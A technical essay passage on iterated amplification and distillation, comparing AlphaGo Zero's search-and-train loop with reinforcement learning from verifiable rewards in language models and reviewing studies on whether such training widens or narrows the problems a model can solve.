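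$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

where Q is the average value found so far after move a, P is the network's probability for it, N counts the simulations that have tried it, and c is a constant.

The second term lets the search try moves that the network rates as unlikely. Suppose the network gives move X a probability of 0.6 and move Y only 0.01, the first 900 simulations all go through X, and c is 1. The second term is then 0.02 for X and 0.30 for Y. Values run from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win, and an untried move starts at 0. The search will therefore choose Y over X next unless X's average value is above about 0.28.

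After the last simulation, the search converts its visit counts into its own move probabilities, π, which usually favor much stronger moves than p does. The program picks a move using π, searches again for the other side, and continues to the end of the game, where the rules determine the result z, which is 1 for the winner and −1 for the loser. Training then adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce

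$$l = (z-v)^2 - \pi^{\top}\log p + c'\,\|\theta\|^2$$

The first term pulls the network's value estimate towards the result of the game, the second pulls its move probabilities towards the search's, and the third keeps the parameters small. In IDA terms, the search is the amplification and the training is the distillation. The network gets a detailed target for every move it plays, whereas RLVR usually gives a single right-or-wrong score for a whole answer.

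DeepMind also ran the fair test of an IDA loop throughout training, though not under that name. After every 1,000 training steps, the newest network played 400 games against the best one so far, each using 1,600 simulations per move. The newest network took over generating training games only if it won more than 55% of those 400 games. This match compares Amp(M1) with Amp(M0) at equal resources. The Elo scale measures playing strength, and a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. A 55% win rate corresponds to a lead of about 35 points. If the gains add up, a hundred such replacements would add about 3,500 points.

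### From random play to 5,185 Elo

The first run lasted about three days and produced 4.9 million games. After 36 hours, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. After 72 hours, it beat AlphaGo Lee 100 games to 0. A second run, with a network about twice as deep, lasted 40 days and produced 29 million games. The resulting program won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which had beaten top professionals online 60 games to 0.

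The learning curves plot the strength of the network and search together, with a fixed 0.4 seconds per move, so they measure the amplified system. It improved smoothly from round to round, without the oscillations and forgetting that earlier research had reported in self-play. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, described the gain in each round as small. Progress was fastest at the start. The smaller network started from random play and passed AlphaGo Lee, which was rated 3,739, after 36 hours. The larger one was about 1,450 points above AlphaGo Lee after 40 days.

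With five seconds per move, the final program was rated 5,185, which *truth from zero* (2017) puts more than 1,500 points above the best human players. Without search, the same network was rated 3,055 when it played its most probable move. That 2,130-point gap implies that the network alone would beat the full program about once in 200,000 games, though nobody has played enough games to check.

The network's rating of 3,055 without search shows how much it had absorbed. It was nearly as strong as AlphaGo Fan, which was rated 3,144 and beat the European champion in 2015 using search on 176 graphics processors. Search still added a lot to the network's play after 40 days of training, but the gap between its ratings with and without search overstates how much was left to distill. The searches used in training were much shorter than the five seconds per move allowed in the rated games, and a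 network of that size may be unable to absorb some of what search calculates.

### Why the search kept amplifying

AlphaGo Zero's search uses the exact rules of Go, so it can compute the position that follows any sequence of moves. A position is often easier to judge once a fight has played out, and averaging many such judgements cancels some of the network's errors. If a simulation reaches the end of the game, the search uses the final score instead of the network's estimate. A better network then improves the next search because its move probabilities direct the simulations to better lines and its values make each simulation more informative. The same 1,600 simulations therefore produce stronger play in the next round.

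An experiment in a simpler game, Hex, isolates a single round of this process. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, independently developed the same loop and named it expert iteration. They used a 9 × 9 board, on which each player tries to connect two opposite edges. The "expert" was a tree search that at first had no neural network and judged positions by playing random moves to the end of the game. The "apprentice" was a neural network trained to imitate the expert.

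After training on about 400,000 of the expert's moves, the apprentice won 87 of 162 games against the expert, so M1 was about as good as Amp(M0). If amplification had meant best-of-k, the loop might have stopped here. But when Anthony and colleagues used the apprentice to guide a new search, that search won 97% of its games against the original expert. Both searches ran 10,000 simulations per move. The network made each simulation take about twice as long, but the extra time can't explain the result, because doubling the original expert's simulations gave it only a 56% win rate against the 10,000-simulation version.

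Anthony and colleagues point out that the improved expert limits how good the next apprentice can become by imitation. Each round raises that limit. Later in training, apprentices without search easily beat experts from earlier rounds. The final search won 75% of its games against MoHex 1.0, a former champion program, when both used the same number of simulations. Performance was still improving when training stopped.

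In the same paper, Anthony and colleagues trained two copies of the same starting network, one with expert iteration and the other with REINFORCE, an older algorithm from the same family as those used in RLVR. REINFORCE makes moves more likely when they led to wins. It uses no search, so the network has to find good moves as well as learn them. Expert iteration produced stronger networks faster and more consistently. The result comes from one small game, but it suggests that the choice of amplifier matters even when the game, the network and the reward are the same.

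The method also works outside Go and Hex. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, which removed some features specific to Go, dropped the 55% test and updated one network continuously. AlphaZero overtook the chess program Stockfish after four hours of training and lost none of their 100 match games. It examined about 80,000 chess positions per second, compared with about 70 million for Stockfish, so it won by choosing better positions to examine.

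### Christiano's reading

Christiano saw AlphaGo Zero as a working example of his scheme. *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, first posted the day after DeepMind's announcement, treats the network as the weak policy and tree search as the amplification. The network learns to do without the compute-heavy search, but the search improves as the network does, so the network's training has a "moving target". Training moves towards a fixed point, where further search would no longer improve the policy.

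A commenter pointed out that each game has a winner, which keeps the network's judgements from drifting away from reality, and that the same network can play the opponent's moves. Christiano agreed that AlphaGo Zero was "better-grounded" than iterated amplification in general and more likely to be stable. AlphaGo Zero avoided the plateau of the earlier critic's imaginary Go network because the winner of each game provided an outside score, which the imaginary network lacked.

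### What language tasks lack

AlphaGo Zero is a counterexample to any claim that reinforcement learning can only sharpen what the starting model already does. Before training, the network had practically no chance of beating Lee Sedol in any realistic number of attempts, so by the standard of pass@k the problem was outside its coverage. After three days of training, it won every game against the program that had beaten him. The case against RLVR therefore has to depend on how language tasks differ from Go. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, likewise claims learning and reasoning beyond the human level only for "the narrow domain of combinatorial board games".

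The lack of a simulator is less of a problem in mathematics, because a language model's position is the text it has written so far, and adding a word determines the next position exactly. A developer could search over partial solutions much as AlphaGo Zero searches over moves. Plain RLVR doesn't do this, so it lacks the amplifier that made the difference in Hex. Tasks that involve other people or the physical world usually have no exact simulator.

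A search over text would also face far more options. A Go player has at most 362 choices, counting the option to pass, and an untrained network gives all of them some probability. DeepMind also added random noise to the network's probabilities at the start of each search, so that the search might try even moves the network had learned to rate as unlikely. A language model chooses from tens of thousands of tokens or more, often thousands of times in one answer. It can try any single token, but random noise is very unlikely to produce a useful new argument. Yue and colleagues suggest poor exploration of this "vast language space" as one possible reason for the limits they found. Another possible reason they give is that the models don't interact with an environment over many turns, which could give them new experience.

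In RLVR, an answer key or a set of unit tests can judge a finished attempt, much as the rules of Go determine the winner of a finished game. But a game between two copies of the same player always produces a winner, however badly both play, so even random games contain something to learn from. In RLVR, every attempt at a mathematics problem can fail, and under GRPO the model learns nothing from a group of answers that are all wrong.

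The biggest difference is that in self-play, the opponent improves at the same rate as the player, so the games stay evenly matched as the standard of play rises. A fixed set of problems doesn't get harder as the model improves. With training, the model always solves more of the problems, which then teach it nothing further, and it may never solve the hardest ones. Few useful problems are then left, even if the model could still learn from others of intermediate difficulty.

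*Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning* (2022) describes this problem for language models that write proofs for an automatic checker. A model given a statement that is too hard has no obvious way to turn it into easier ones. But the paper also reports that expert iteration, here a cycle of searching for proofs and training on them, solved steadily harder statements when the collection of statements covered a wide enough range of difficulty. It didn't need example proofs of those statements, and it did much better than proof search alone with the same amount of computation. A good range of problems can therefore partly replace an opponent, at least until the model has solved the hardest ones within its reach. In other work, such as *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026), models set problems for each other.

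### Starting without a base model

AlphaGo Zero's network started with random parameters, so there was no pretraining to limit how far it could improve or steer it away from a good strategy. During training it rediscovered standard corner sequences that professionals use, and later favored previously unknown variations. The size of its network or the limits of its search could still have stopped it from improving, but the quality of human games could not, because it didn't train on any.

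AlphaGo Zero needed an enormous amount of practice. If a game lasts about 200 moves, its three-day run alone required some 1.6 trillion simulations. AlphaZero used 5,000 of Google's specialized AI chips just to generate games. A network of the same design that learned from human games was stronger at first, but AlphaGo Zero overtook it within 24 hours.

That comparison shows the limit of imitation alone, because the network trained on human games didn't go through the loop. AlphaGo Master is closer to a pretrained language model that then undergoes reinforcement learning. It learned from human games before training by self-play with the same algorithm as AlphaGo Zero. It finished about 330 points below AlphaGo Zero, but it also used hand-designed features and a different way of evaluating positions, so learning from human games may not explain the gap. It still became far stronger than the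 human players whose games it learned from. Pretraining therefore doesn't have to limit a loop to the level of the pretraining data if the amplifier is strong enough.

Language models can't realistically skip pretraining. Two random Go players still produce a winner, but a model that outputs random tokens will almost never solve a mathematics problem. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, its chance of producing one particular ten-token answer is one in 10⁵⁰. An answer key gives no useful feedback until the model can solve some of the problems, so the model has to learn to do that from existing text before RLVR can begin.

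## The 2025 Tsinghua study: more reliable models, fewer solvable problems

Pretraining gives a language model enough skill to earn its first rewards. Yue and colleagues studied how much reinforcement learning improves the model after that. They found that the trained model solves more problems than its starting model when each gets a few attempts per problem, but fewer when each gets many.

Researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek had reported the same pattern in February 2024 in the DeepSeekMath paper, which introduced GRPO. They concluded that training had made the model more likely to give correct answers it could already produce, without improving its underlying abilities. Yue and colleagues point out that this evidence came from a single instruction-tuned model and two mathematics benchmarks, so they set out to test many more models and benchmarks.

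### Models, benchmarks and sampling

For mathematics, the starting models were Alibaba's Qwen2.5 at 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, a 7-billion version of Qwen2.5 specialized in mathematics, and Meta's LLaMA-3.1-8B. Other groups had already released the reinforcement-trained counterparts. Most came from the SimpleRLZoo project, which had used GRPO on school and competition problems and rewarded only correct final answers. Two more, Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B, were included because they did well on the 2024 AIME, a hard American school competition with 30 problems. The six benchmarks ranged from the easy GSM8K to the AIME.

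The coding models included DeepCoder-14B, which Yue and colleagues describe as the strongest open RLVR-trained coding model. One coding benchmark, LiveCodeBench, contributed 279 problems published between August 2024 and January 2025. For questions about images, Yue and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on geometry problems and tested it on two benchmarks. They removed the multiple-choice questions from both because a model given many attempts would soon guess the right option.

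Both models in each pair received the same prompt and sampled at a temperature of 0.6, with up to 16,384 tokens per answer in mathematics. The largest k was 128 on the bigger mathematics benchmarks and 1,024 on the smallest. The prompts left out the worked examples that evaluators commonly give base models, because such examples might themselves improve the reasoning. Without them, base models often produce badly formatted or nonsensical text, so some of the trained models' advantage on the first attempt probably comes only from having learned how to present an answer.

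### Where the curves cross

The curves crossed on every mathematics benchmark, usually when k reached the tens or hundreds. On AIME, the Oat-Zero and DAPO models began nearly 30 points ahead of the models they were trained from but fell behind them as k increased. On Minerva, a benchmark with many physics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 points at k = 128. Results on code and image questions were broadly similar.

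According to the study's lists of solved problems, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 AIME problems at least once. The trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In one stretch of about 50 LiveCodeBench problems, the trained model solved one problem that the base model did not, but failed to solve four that the base model did.

The models in these comparisons had at most 32 billion parameters, which was one early reason to doubt the result. In their talk at NeurIPS in late 2025, where the paper was a runner-up for best paper, Yue and colleagues listed models with up to 72 billion. They also reported that the conclusion held in a preliminary test of Magistral-Medium, a model from Mistral that relied purely on RLVR and was close to the frontier in reasoning when it came out in mid-2025. By then they claimed only that RLVR as the open-source community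 currently practises it "may not yet deliver" a moment like AlphaGo's, which leaves open what longer or larger training might do.

The released models differ in their data and training recipes, so Yue and colleagues also ran their own experiment. They trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model with six algorithms (PPO, GRPO, Reinforce++, RLOO, ReMax and DAPO) on 2,000 competition problems from Omni-MATH and kept another 821 for testing. Each training step used 128 problems, with eight attempts at each. They left out the KL penalty, which keeps a model close to its starting point, so the penalty can't explain any ceiling in these runs. When they added a small KL penalty to GRPO, first-attempt accuracy stayed about the same, but pass@128 was well below that of the version without it.

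The paper compares the algorithms by subtracting each trained model's pass@1 from the base model's pass@256. In IDA terms, this is the gap between M1 and Amp(M0), the amplified performance that the distillation step failed to capture. The paper reports gaps from 42.6 points for RLOO to 43.9 for GRPO, so every algorithm fell far short of distilling what the base model could solve in 256 attempts. (The paper's detailed scores imply a slightly wider range, from 41.0 for RLOO to 45.3 for ReMax.) Whether the loop can continue depends on Amp(M1), which this gap doesn't measure.

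The scores for GRPO at different stages of training do allow that comparison:

| GRPO steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Test problems, pass@1 | Test problems, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
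| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

Between steps 150 and 450, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell from 66.3% to 64.3%. On the test problems, pass@256 fell from 69.1% before training to 63.9% at the end, a net loss of about 43 problems out of 821. If amplification means best-of-256, the second round of amplification solves fewer problems than the first.

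Most of that loss came late. At step 150, GRPO was within a point of the base model on the test problems, and three of the other algorithms were slightly ahead of it, by 0.1 to 0.6 points. After that, accuracy rose another 16 points on the training problems but only three on the test problems. With 128 problems per step, 450 steps go through a set of 2,000 about 29 times, so the model was probably learning those particular problems more than mathematics in general. A larger or more varied set might have delayed the losses.

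Several readers of the study objected that the trained models did better than the base model on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems outside their training set. At k = 256, all six algorithms scored between 96.4% and 97.4%, against 96.2% for the base model. One reader thought this was critically important, because commercial models train on hundreds or thousands of kinds of task. But the lead amounts to between one and six problems, and the base model missed only 19, so there was little room to show a difference in either direction. Another reader extended the curves by eye and expected them to cross between 512 and 1,024 attempts. The GRPO model also lost its lead with more training, and by step 300 it was just behind the base model at k = 256. The MATH500 results give a reason to doubt that the loss of coverage is immediate and universal, but they are weak evidence that coverage grows.

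### Why easy problems gain and rare solutions vanish

In theory, reinforcement learning shouldn't make any problem harder. The objective from *Tulu 3*, with its price β on drifting from the starting model, has an exact solution. If q(y|x) is the starting model's probability of giving response y to question x, the ideal trained model gives

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{q(y|x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

where R is 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one, and Z(x) rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Every correct response gets the same boost relative to the wrong ones. A response that starts out a million times rarer than another correct response stays a million times rarer. This explains why new solutions seldom appear, and Wu and colleagues chose the image of an invisible leash for roughly this reason. But this formula, like Mroueh's, raises every success rate that starts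 strictly between 0 and 1, so the losses must come from something it leaves out.

*Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (Kim, Shrestha and colleagues, 2025) traces the lost problems to sampling. Suppose GRPO draws eight responses per question. If the model solves a question twice in 256 tries, all eight responses will be wrong about 94% of the time, so the question will have no effect on the update. For a question it solves 96 times in 256, that happens only about 2% of the time. Easier questions therefore determine almost every update. Because all questions share one set of parameters, an update that favors the usual approach to easy questions can make the model even less likely to try the unusual approach a hard question needs. Only a correct response to the hard question would counteract this, and such responses become rarer as training continues.

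They tested this on two Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, which they trained on 7,500 competition problems. They drew 256 responses to each question before and after training, and grouped the questions by how many responses were correct before training. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose by an average of 36.6 percentage points on training questions that started with 65 to 128 correct responses. It rose by 0.6 points on those that started with one to four, and by 0.5 points on those that started with none.

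These figures are good evidence that the benefit goes to questions of middling difficulty, but weaker evidence that training harms performance on the hardest ones. Among test questions with one to four correct responses before training, 16.7% had none afterward, but a question with an unchanged success rate of 2 in 256 would have no correct responses in about 13% of repeat tests. A gain of half a percentage point could also matter for a loop that samples heavily, because a question with a success rate of 0.5% yields at least one correct answer in 256 attempts about 72% of the time. If the gain was spread evenly, it would make many new questions solvable. It more likely came from a few questions that improved a lot, since pass@k at large k didn't rise in these experiments.

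Yue and colleagues tried a remedy this account suggests, drawing more responses per question so that rare successes show up more often. Increasing the number of responses from 8 to 32 raised pass@128, as the account predicts. The base model still scored higher, although the run stopped at 220 steps because of its cost.

### Counting gains and losses

A drop in pass@k is a net figure, so it can hide how many questions a model gained and lost in training. Wu and colleagues counted these question by question. The 1.5-billion-parameter model lost 175 questions and gained 48, while the starting and trained models both solved another 2,388 and neither solved the remaining 793. Those 793 matter most for a loop meant to expand the range of problems a model can solve, and the 48 gained are few by comparison.

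The larger models lost fewer questions. Two models with 7 billion parameters lost 56 and 86 questions and gained 28 and 26. Two with 14 billion lost 23 each and gained 8 and 16. Size may not explain the smaller losses, because the models were also trained differently and the larger ones were tested on fewer questions outside mathematics. In mathematics, the starting models could already solve more than nine in ten questions with thousands of attempts, so there was little left to gain.

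Gains were more common outside mathematics. Of the 48 newly solved questions, 39 were on tasks such as logic puzzles, code and general science. Wu and colleagues offer two possible explanations. The first is that rewarding complete solutions could make the model better at combining small operations it already performs fairly well, which would help with tasks such as coloring a graph, where many operations must all be correct. This resembles the argument about reliable steps. The second is that training might teach the model to write answers in the form the checker accepts. They had repaired many of the starting model's formatting errors before counting, which weakens the second explanation but doesn't rule it out.

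The Tsinghua researchers also followed one 300-step run of DAPO, a variant of GRPO, on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, testing it with 256 attempts per question. On 675 olympiad problems, the model at step 30 solved 13 that the starting model had not, but failed 22 that the starting model had solved. By step 300, those counts were 5 and 61, and pass@256 had fallen from 88.0% at the start to 79.7%. On Minerva and the 2025 AIME, the model solved slightly more problems than the starting model at some intermediate steps, then fell below it. A loop that always continues from the latest version would lose those early gains.

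### Right answers from wrong reasoning

The most developed objection is that pass@k counts right answers reached by wrong reasoning. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) proposed a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if both the answer and the reasoning behind it (the "chain of thought") are correct.

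Wen and colleagues compared the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model with the trained model DAPO-Qwen-32B. On ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up with the trained model and sometimes overtook it, as the Tsinghua group had found. On the stricter measure, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME at every k up to 1,024. The 2025 result is more convincing because those problems came out after the base model's training data ended. The models differed little on two easier benchmarks, where the base model soon found sound solutions, and the trained model showed no improvement on Minerva. Wen and colleagues suggest that Minerva's physics problems and free-form answers were too unlike the training data, which consisted of mathematics problems with whole-number answers.

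They also explain why rewarding only the answer can improve the reasoning. Let p be the share of attempts with sound reasoning, a the chance that sound reasoning reaches the right answer, and b the chance that unsound reasoning does. For large groups, the average GRPO score of an attempt with sound reasoning is

$$\frac{(1-p)(a-b)}{\sigma}$$

where σ is the spread of rewards in the group. An attempt with unsound reasoning averages −p(a−b)/σ. If p is 0.1, a is 0.9 and b is 0.2, these come to about 1.42 and −0.16, so training favors sound reasoning although the checker never looks at it. The argument requires a to exceed b, and it requires some sound attempts to begin with. It therefore fits the view that training strengthens what the base model already does, and mainly disputes how much of the base model's coverage was real.

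To check for lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read every solution that reached the right answer on the hardest problems the models solved, those with a success rate below 5%. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME, after they removed problems that the base model could guess without any working, the figures were 5 of 6 for the base model (leaving out one unclear case) and 4 of 6 for the trained model. By this check, the base model relied on luck no more than the trained model did. Luck is also unlikely to explain their coding results, since a program rarely passes a full set of unit tests by accident.

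These hand checks covered few problems, and sound reasoning is hard to define. The Tsinghua paper gives, as an example of correct reasoning, the 7-billion-parameter base model's answer to an AIME question about how many of 900 residents own all four of certain items. After two failed starts, the model writes down the right equation. It then adds up one group of numbers to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, and another to get 805 instead of 905. The two errors cancel, so the model reaches the correct answer, 73. Whether this counts as sound reasoning depends on how strictly the reader judges the arithmetic.

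The stricter measure depends on the same kind of judgement. An 8-billion-parameter model, distilled from a version of DeepSeek's R1, graded each solution several times. Wen and colleagues checked some of its verdicts by hand and found the same gap on AIME whether they required at least one, most or all of the verdicts to be favorable. These checks are better at ruling out random errors than a consistent bias. The study's definition of correct reasoning includes completeness, and a grader trained on a reasoning model's long, explicit solutions may mark down a base model's terse ones.

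For IDA, which of the two measures applies depends on the verifier in the loop. If amplification keeps every attempt with the right final answer, ordinary pass@k describes what it can find, and lucky guesses enter the next round's training data along with real solutions. Wen and colleagues saw something like this in their own training run. After 180 steps, the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly nearly every time, but a substantial fraction of those answers rested on flawed reasoning. If the verifier could reliably judge the reasoning instead, the AIME results suggest that Amp(M1) would beat Amp(M0) on that test even with a thousand attempts.

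### Less variety or less ability

If pass@k is lower because the trained model's attempts have become more alike (diversity loss), and not because the model has lost ability, more varied sampling should let it solve the missing problems again.

Yue and colleagues tested whether the trained model's lower entropy explains the narrowing. Entropy measures how uncertain a model is about each next token. They raised the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's, which on one benchmark meant going from 0.6 to 0.9. The trained model's pass@k improved slightly, but the base model stayed ahead at large k. They concluded that lower entropy explains only part of the narrowing.

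Raising the temperature is a crude way to restore variety, however, because it makes word choice less predictable without necessarily producing a different approach to the problem. Wu and colleagues measured the entropy of each model's next token and the entropy of its final answers over 32 attempts. In one 1.5-billion-parameter model, training made the next token less predictable, raising average token entropy from 0.44 to 0.52, but made the final answers much more consistent, lowering answer entropy from 1.30 to 0.66. Some of that consistency is just higher accuracy, since correct answers to a problem all agree. Matching token entropy therefore doesn't show that two models explore equally many solutions, so the test doesn't refute the objection.

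Even if the objection is right, a loop that samples only from the latest model still has the problem, because the next round can learn only from solutions that M1 actually produces. But the cause affects how the problem can be fixed. A developer can recover lost variety by sampling from older versions of the model or by rewarding attempts that differ from one another, whereas a missing ability has to come from a new source.

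### What low perplexity measures

The claim that trained models add no new reasoning also rests on a test of perplexity. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a model, averaged over its tokens. For a response of T tokens, y₁ to y_T, to a problem x, it is

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(y_t\,|\,x, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})\right)$$

A model's perplexity on a response is 1 if it gives every token a probability of 1, and it rises as the tokens become less probable. Yue and colleagues picked two AIME problems at random, sampled 16 responses to each from the base model and 16 from the trained model, and measured the base model's perplexity on every response. Its perplexity on the trained model's responses fell in the lower part of the range for its own responses. Yue and colleagues inferred that the base model was already very likely to produce responses like the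 trained model's.

Two problems is a very small sample for a claim about all the reasoning a model can do. Perplexity is also an average over tokens, so padding lowers it, as noted in the test of o4-mini's program. Suppose a solution depends on ten surprising tokens, each with a probability of 0.001, and every other token has a probability of 0.9. At 100 tokens, the solution's perplexity is about 2.2. If predictable text is added to bring it to 1,000 tokens, its perplexity drops to about 1.2, although the ten surprising tokens are as unlikely as before.

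Trained models seem to vary in whether they pad their answers. Kim and colleagues found that their small trained models' answers were not noticeably longer and contained no more words such as "wait" that signal second thoughts. In the comparisons by Wu and colleagues, training shortened one model's average response from 10,422 to 6,479 tokens and lengthened another's from 1,426 to 4,989. So wordiness could be the explanation in some cases, but not in general.

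The problems that the model solved only before or only after training provide a more informative test. Wu and colleagues took solutions by two stronger models, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4, and measured their perplexity under a 1.5-billion-parameter model before and after training. Lower perplexity means the model assigns a solution higher probability. For olympiad problems that only the trained model had solved, the perplexity of Sonnet 4's solutions fell from 1.65 to 1.38. For AIME problems that only the starting model had solved, it rose from 1.70 to 2.12. For AIME problems neither model had solved, it rose from 8.76 to 14.91. Training had made good solutions more likely on the few problems the model gained and less likely on those it lost or never solved, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that training only selects the best solutions the model could already produce.

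### Why a stronger teacher does not rescue the loop

Yue and colleagues found that one kind of training, distillation, did widen coverage. DeepSeek had trained the 7-billion-parameter mathematics version of Qwen2.5 on reasoning written by R1, a much larger model. The trained model beat the original at every k tested in the study. Since IDA also distills a model in every round, this result might seem to answer the skeptics.

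Distillation from R1 doesn't show what IDA can do, because R1 was a separate model with its own pretraining. Its answers could include facts and methods that the smaller model lacked. In IDA, the teacher for M1 is Amp(M0), which is M0 with more resources. When amplification is best-of-k, M0 writes every example in the training data.

Kim and colleagues tried to separate the effects of a teacher's reasoning style from those of its knowledge. They compared DeepSeek's distilled model, reportedly trained on 800,000 R1 responses, with one they trained only on teacher responses to questions the base model could already answer. Their model was thus exposed to a better reasoning style but little new knowledge. Both models became more accurate, but coverage rose meaningfully only in DeepSeek's. Their own model improved on easier questions but got worse on the hardest, as under RLVR. They concluded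 that distillation widens coverage by adding new knowledge. The two models may also have differed in the amount of training data, so the experiment doesn't fully isolate knowledge as the cause.

Another of their experiments comes much closer to a round of IDA. They sampled 256 responses to each training question from the 1.5-billion-parameter base model, kept up to eight correct ones, and trained the base model on them. Accuracy rose from 64.0% to 74.7% on the training questions, but only from 62.6% to 63.4% on the test questions. When they did the same with the reinforcement-trained model, using its own correct responses, its test accuracy went from 74.8% to 74.4%. Selecting and distilling one large batch of a model's own work did little to improve its accuracy on new problems, with or without prior reinforcement learning.

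When Kim and colleagues instead trained the base model on the reinforcement-trained model's answers, its test accuracy reached 74.2%, much higher than with its own answers and almost as high as the reinforcement-trained model's. Both sets of answers were correct and covered the same training questions, so the reinforcement-trained model's solutions must have had some quality that the base model's correct samples lacked. One likely reason is that RLVR draws new samples from the updated model after every small step, whereas the single batch came entirely from the original model. RLVR also learns from wrong answers, which the batch left out. Many small rounds therefore improved accuracy more than a single large one did, which gives some support to the idea of compounding, but they did not increase the number of solvable problems.

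The same distinction applies to the supervised training that Wu and colleagues compared with reinforcement learning. On Minerva, the supervised model reached 66.9% with 256 attempts and the reinforcement-trained model reached 55.2%, although the reinforcement-trained model led on the first attempt, 40.8% to 36.0%. But the supervised model also learned from worked solutions, and some of its wider coverage may come from information in them.

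Both results show that a 7-billion-parameter model can gain wider coverage from training when the examples contain it. Best-of-k therefore limits these models by giving the distillation step too little to learn from, and the distillation step itself is not the limit. A stronger amplifier might give it more, as tree search did in Hex.

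## Longer training, harder problems and a trillion-parameter model

Most of the evidence for a ceiling comes from models with 32 billion parameters or fewer, trained for a few hundred steps. A larger model may contain more rare solutions, and longer training allows more time to find them. If small models and short runs produced the ceiling, it reflects research budgets and is weak evidence about how far IDA can go.

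### Ring-Zero

In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) applied RLVR to a base model with a trillion parameters, 63 billion of which are active for any one token. The model had no prior supervised training on worked solutions. For comparison, they trained a 104-billion-parameter model from the same family in the same way.

The model made 16 attempts at each question, which the researchers scored against each other as in GRPO. An attempt earned one point for the right answer and one for the required format. The limit on response length began at about 4,000 tokens and doubled every 800 steps until it reached 64,000. A weak KL penalty held the model near a reference copy, but every 400 steps the researchers replaced that copy with the latest version of the model. In Mroueh's formula, this replacement lets gains from sampling build up from one round to the next.

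Size helped a great deal. After 3,600 steps, the trillion-parameter model solved 89.1% of the 2024 AIME problems in one attempt, while the smaller model was still below 72% after 5,200 steps.

Tang and colleagues also tracked pass@1024 during early training. It rose at first and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept climbing. They concluded that training has a "discovery" phase, which brings out reasoning patterns the base model had never shown, followed by a "sharpening" phase, which makes the model reliable on problems it can already sometimes solve.

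If they are right, the claim that RLVR never widens coverage is false, at least at this size. With best-of-1,024 as the amplifier, a model from the end of the discovery phase solves more problems than the base model did, so another round of amplification produces new solutions to distill. Once pass@1024 is flat, Amp(M2) solves about as many problems as Amp(M1), so coverage stops growing and further rounds only reduce the number of samples needed to solve those problems.

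It's less clear what the model discovered. Tang and colleagues note that the base model rarely wrote out step-by-step derivations. A model that guesses without working through the problem, or never puts its answer in the required form, can fail 1,024 times on a problem it has the knowledge to solve. Some of the early rise in pass@1024 may therefore come from learning to write long solutions that end with an answer in the right form. That skill is useful in an IDA loop because a long solution breaks a problem into parts, but a model can only learn it once.

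The plateau is ambiguous too. The discussion of the result describes the shape of the curve but doesn't name the benchmark or give the scores. On a 30-problem contest, a curve can go flat because the model already solves nearly every problem within 1,024 attempts. The researchers also tracked pass@1024 only early on, so they would have missed any later growth.

They attribute the limit to pretraining, which they call "a rigid upper bound". They argue that if the pretraining data lacks a concept or a proof technique, reinforcement learning can't invent it. This is a reasonable guess, but they didn't test it. A test would need base models that differ in what they know, and these two differed in size. The paper also lists limits that are easier to fix, including the 64,000-token window and training sets dominated by easy problems. About two-thirds of the problems in their data needed no more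 than 4,000 tokens to solve, and they found that training on too many such problems stalled progress.

### A second round at a trillion parameters

The later stages of Ring-Zero come close to a second round of IDA. Tang and colleagues sampled several solutions to each question from the trained model, kept the shortest correct one, and had the model cut anything redundant from it. They then trained the original base model on the results and ran reinforcement learning again, this time without the KL penalty. The table shows single-attempt accuracy, averaged over 64 runs, on the AIME, HMMT (a student tournament) and a set of olympiad-level problems.

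| Stage | AIME 2026 | HMMT, February 2026 | IMOAnswerBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reinforcement learning | 84.2% | 66.2% | 59.3% |
| Distillation into the base model | 88.1% | 71.2% | 63.8% |
| Second reinforcement learning | 92.5% | 78.1% | 72.7% |

The distilled model beat the model that generated its training data by four or five points. Kim and colleagues had tried a similar step with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and saw almost no change on new problems. One possible reason is that the trillion-parameter model's long first stage produced better solutions to distill. The second run of reinforcement learning then added four to nine points, with the largest gain on the hardest benchmark.

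All of these scores are pass@1, though, which can rise by the same amount whether training made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve or enabled it to solve new ones. Comparing pass@1024 after each of the two reinforcement learning stages would show whether the second stage extended the range of problems the model could solve. Unfortunately, the paper doesn't report that comparison, and few groups can afford to run it.

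### Early growth or late growth

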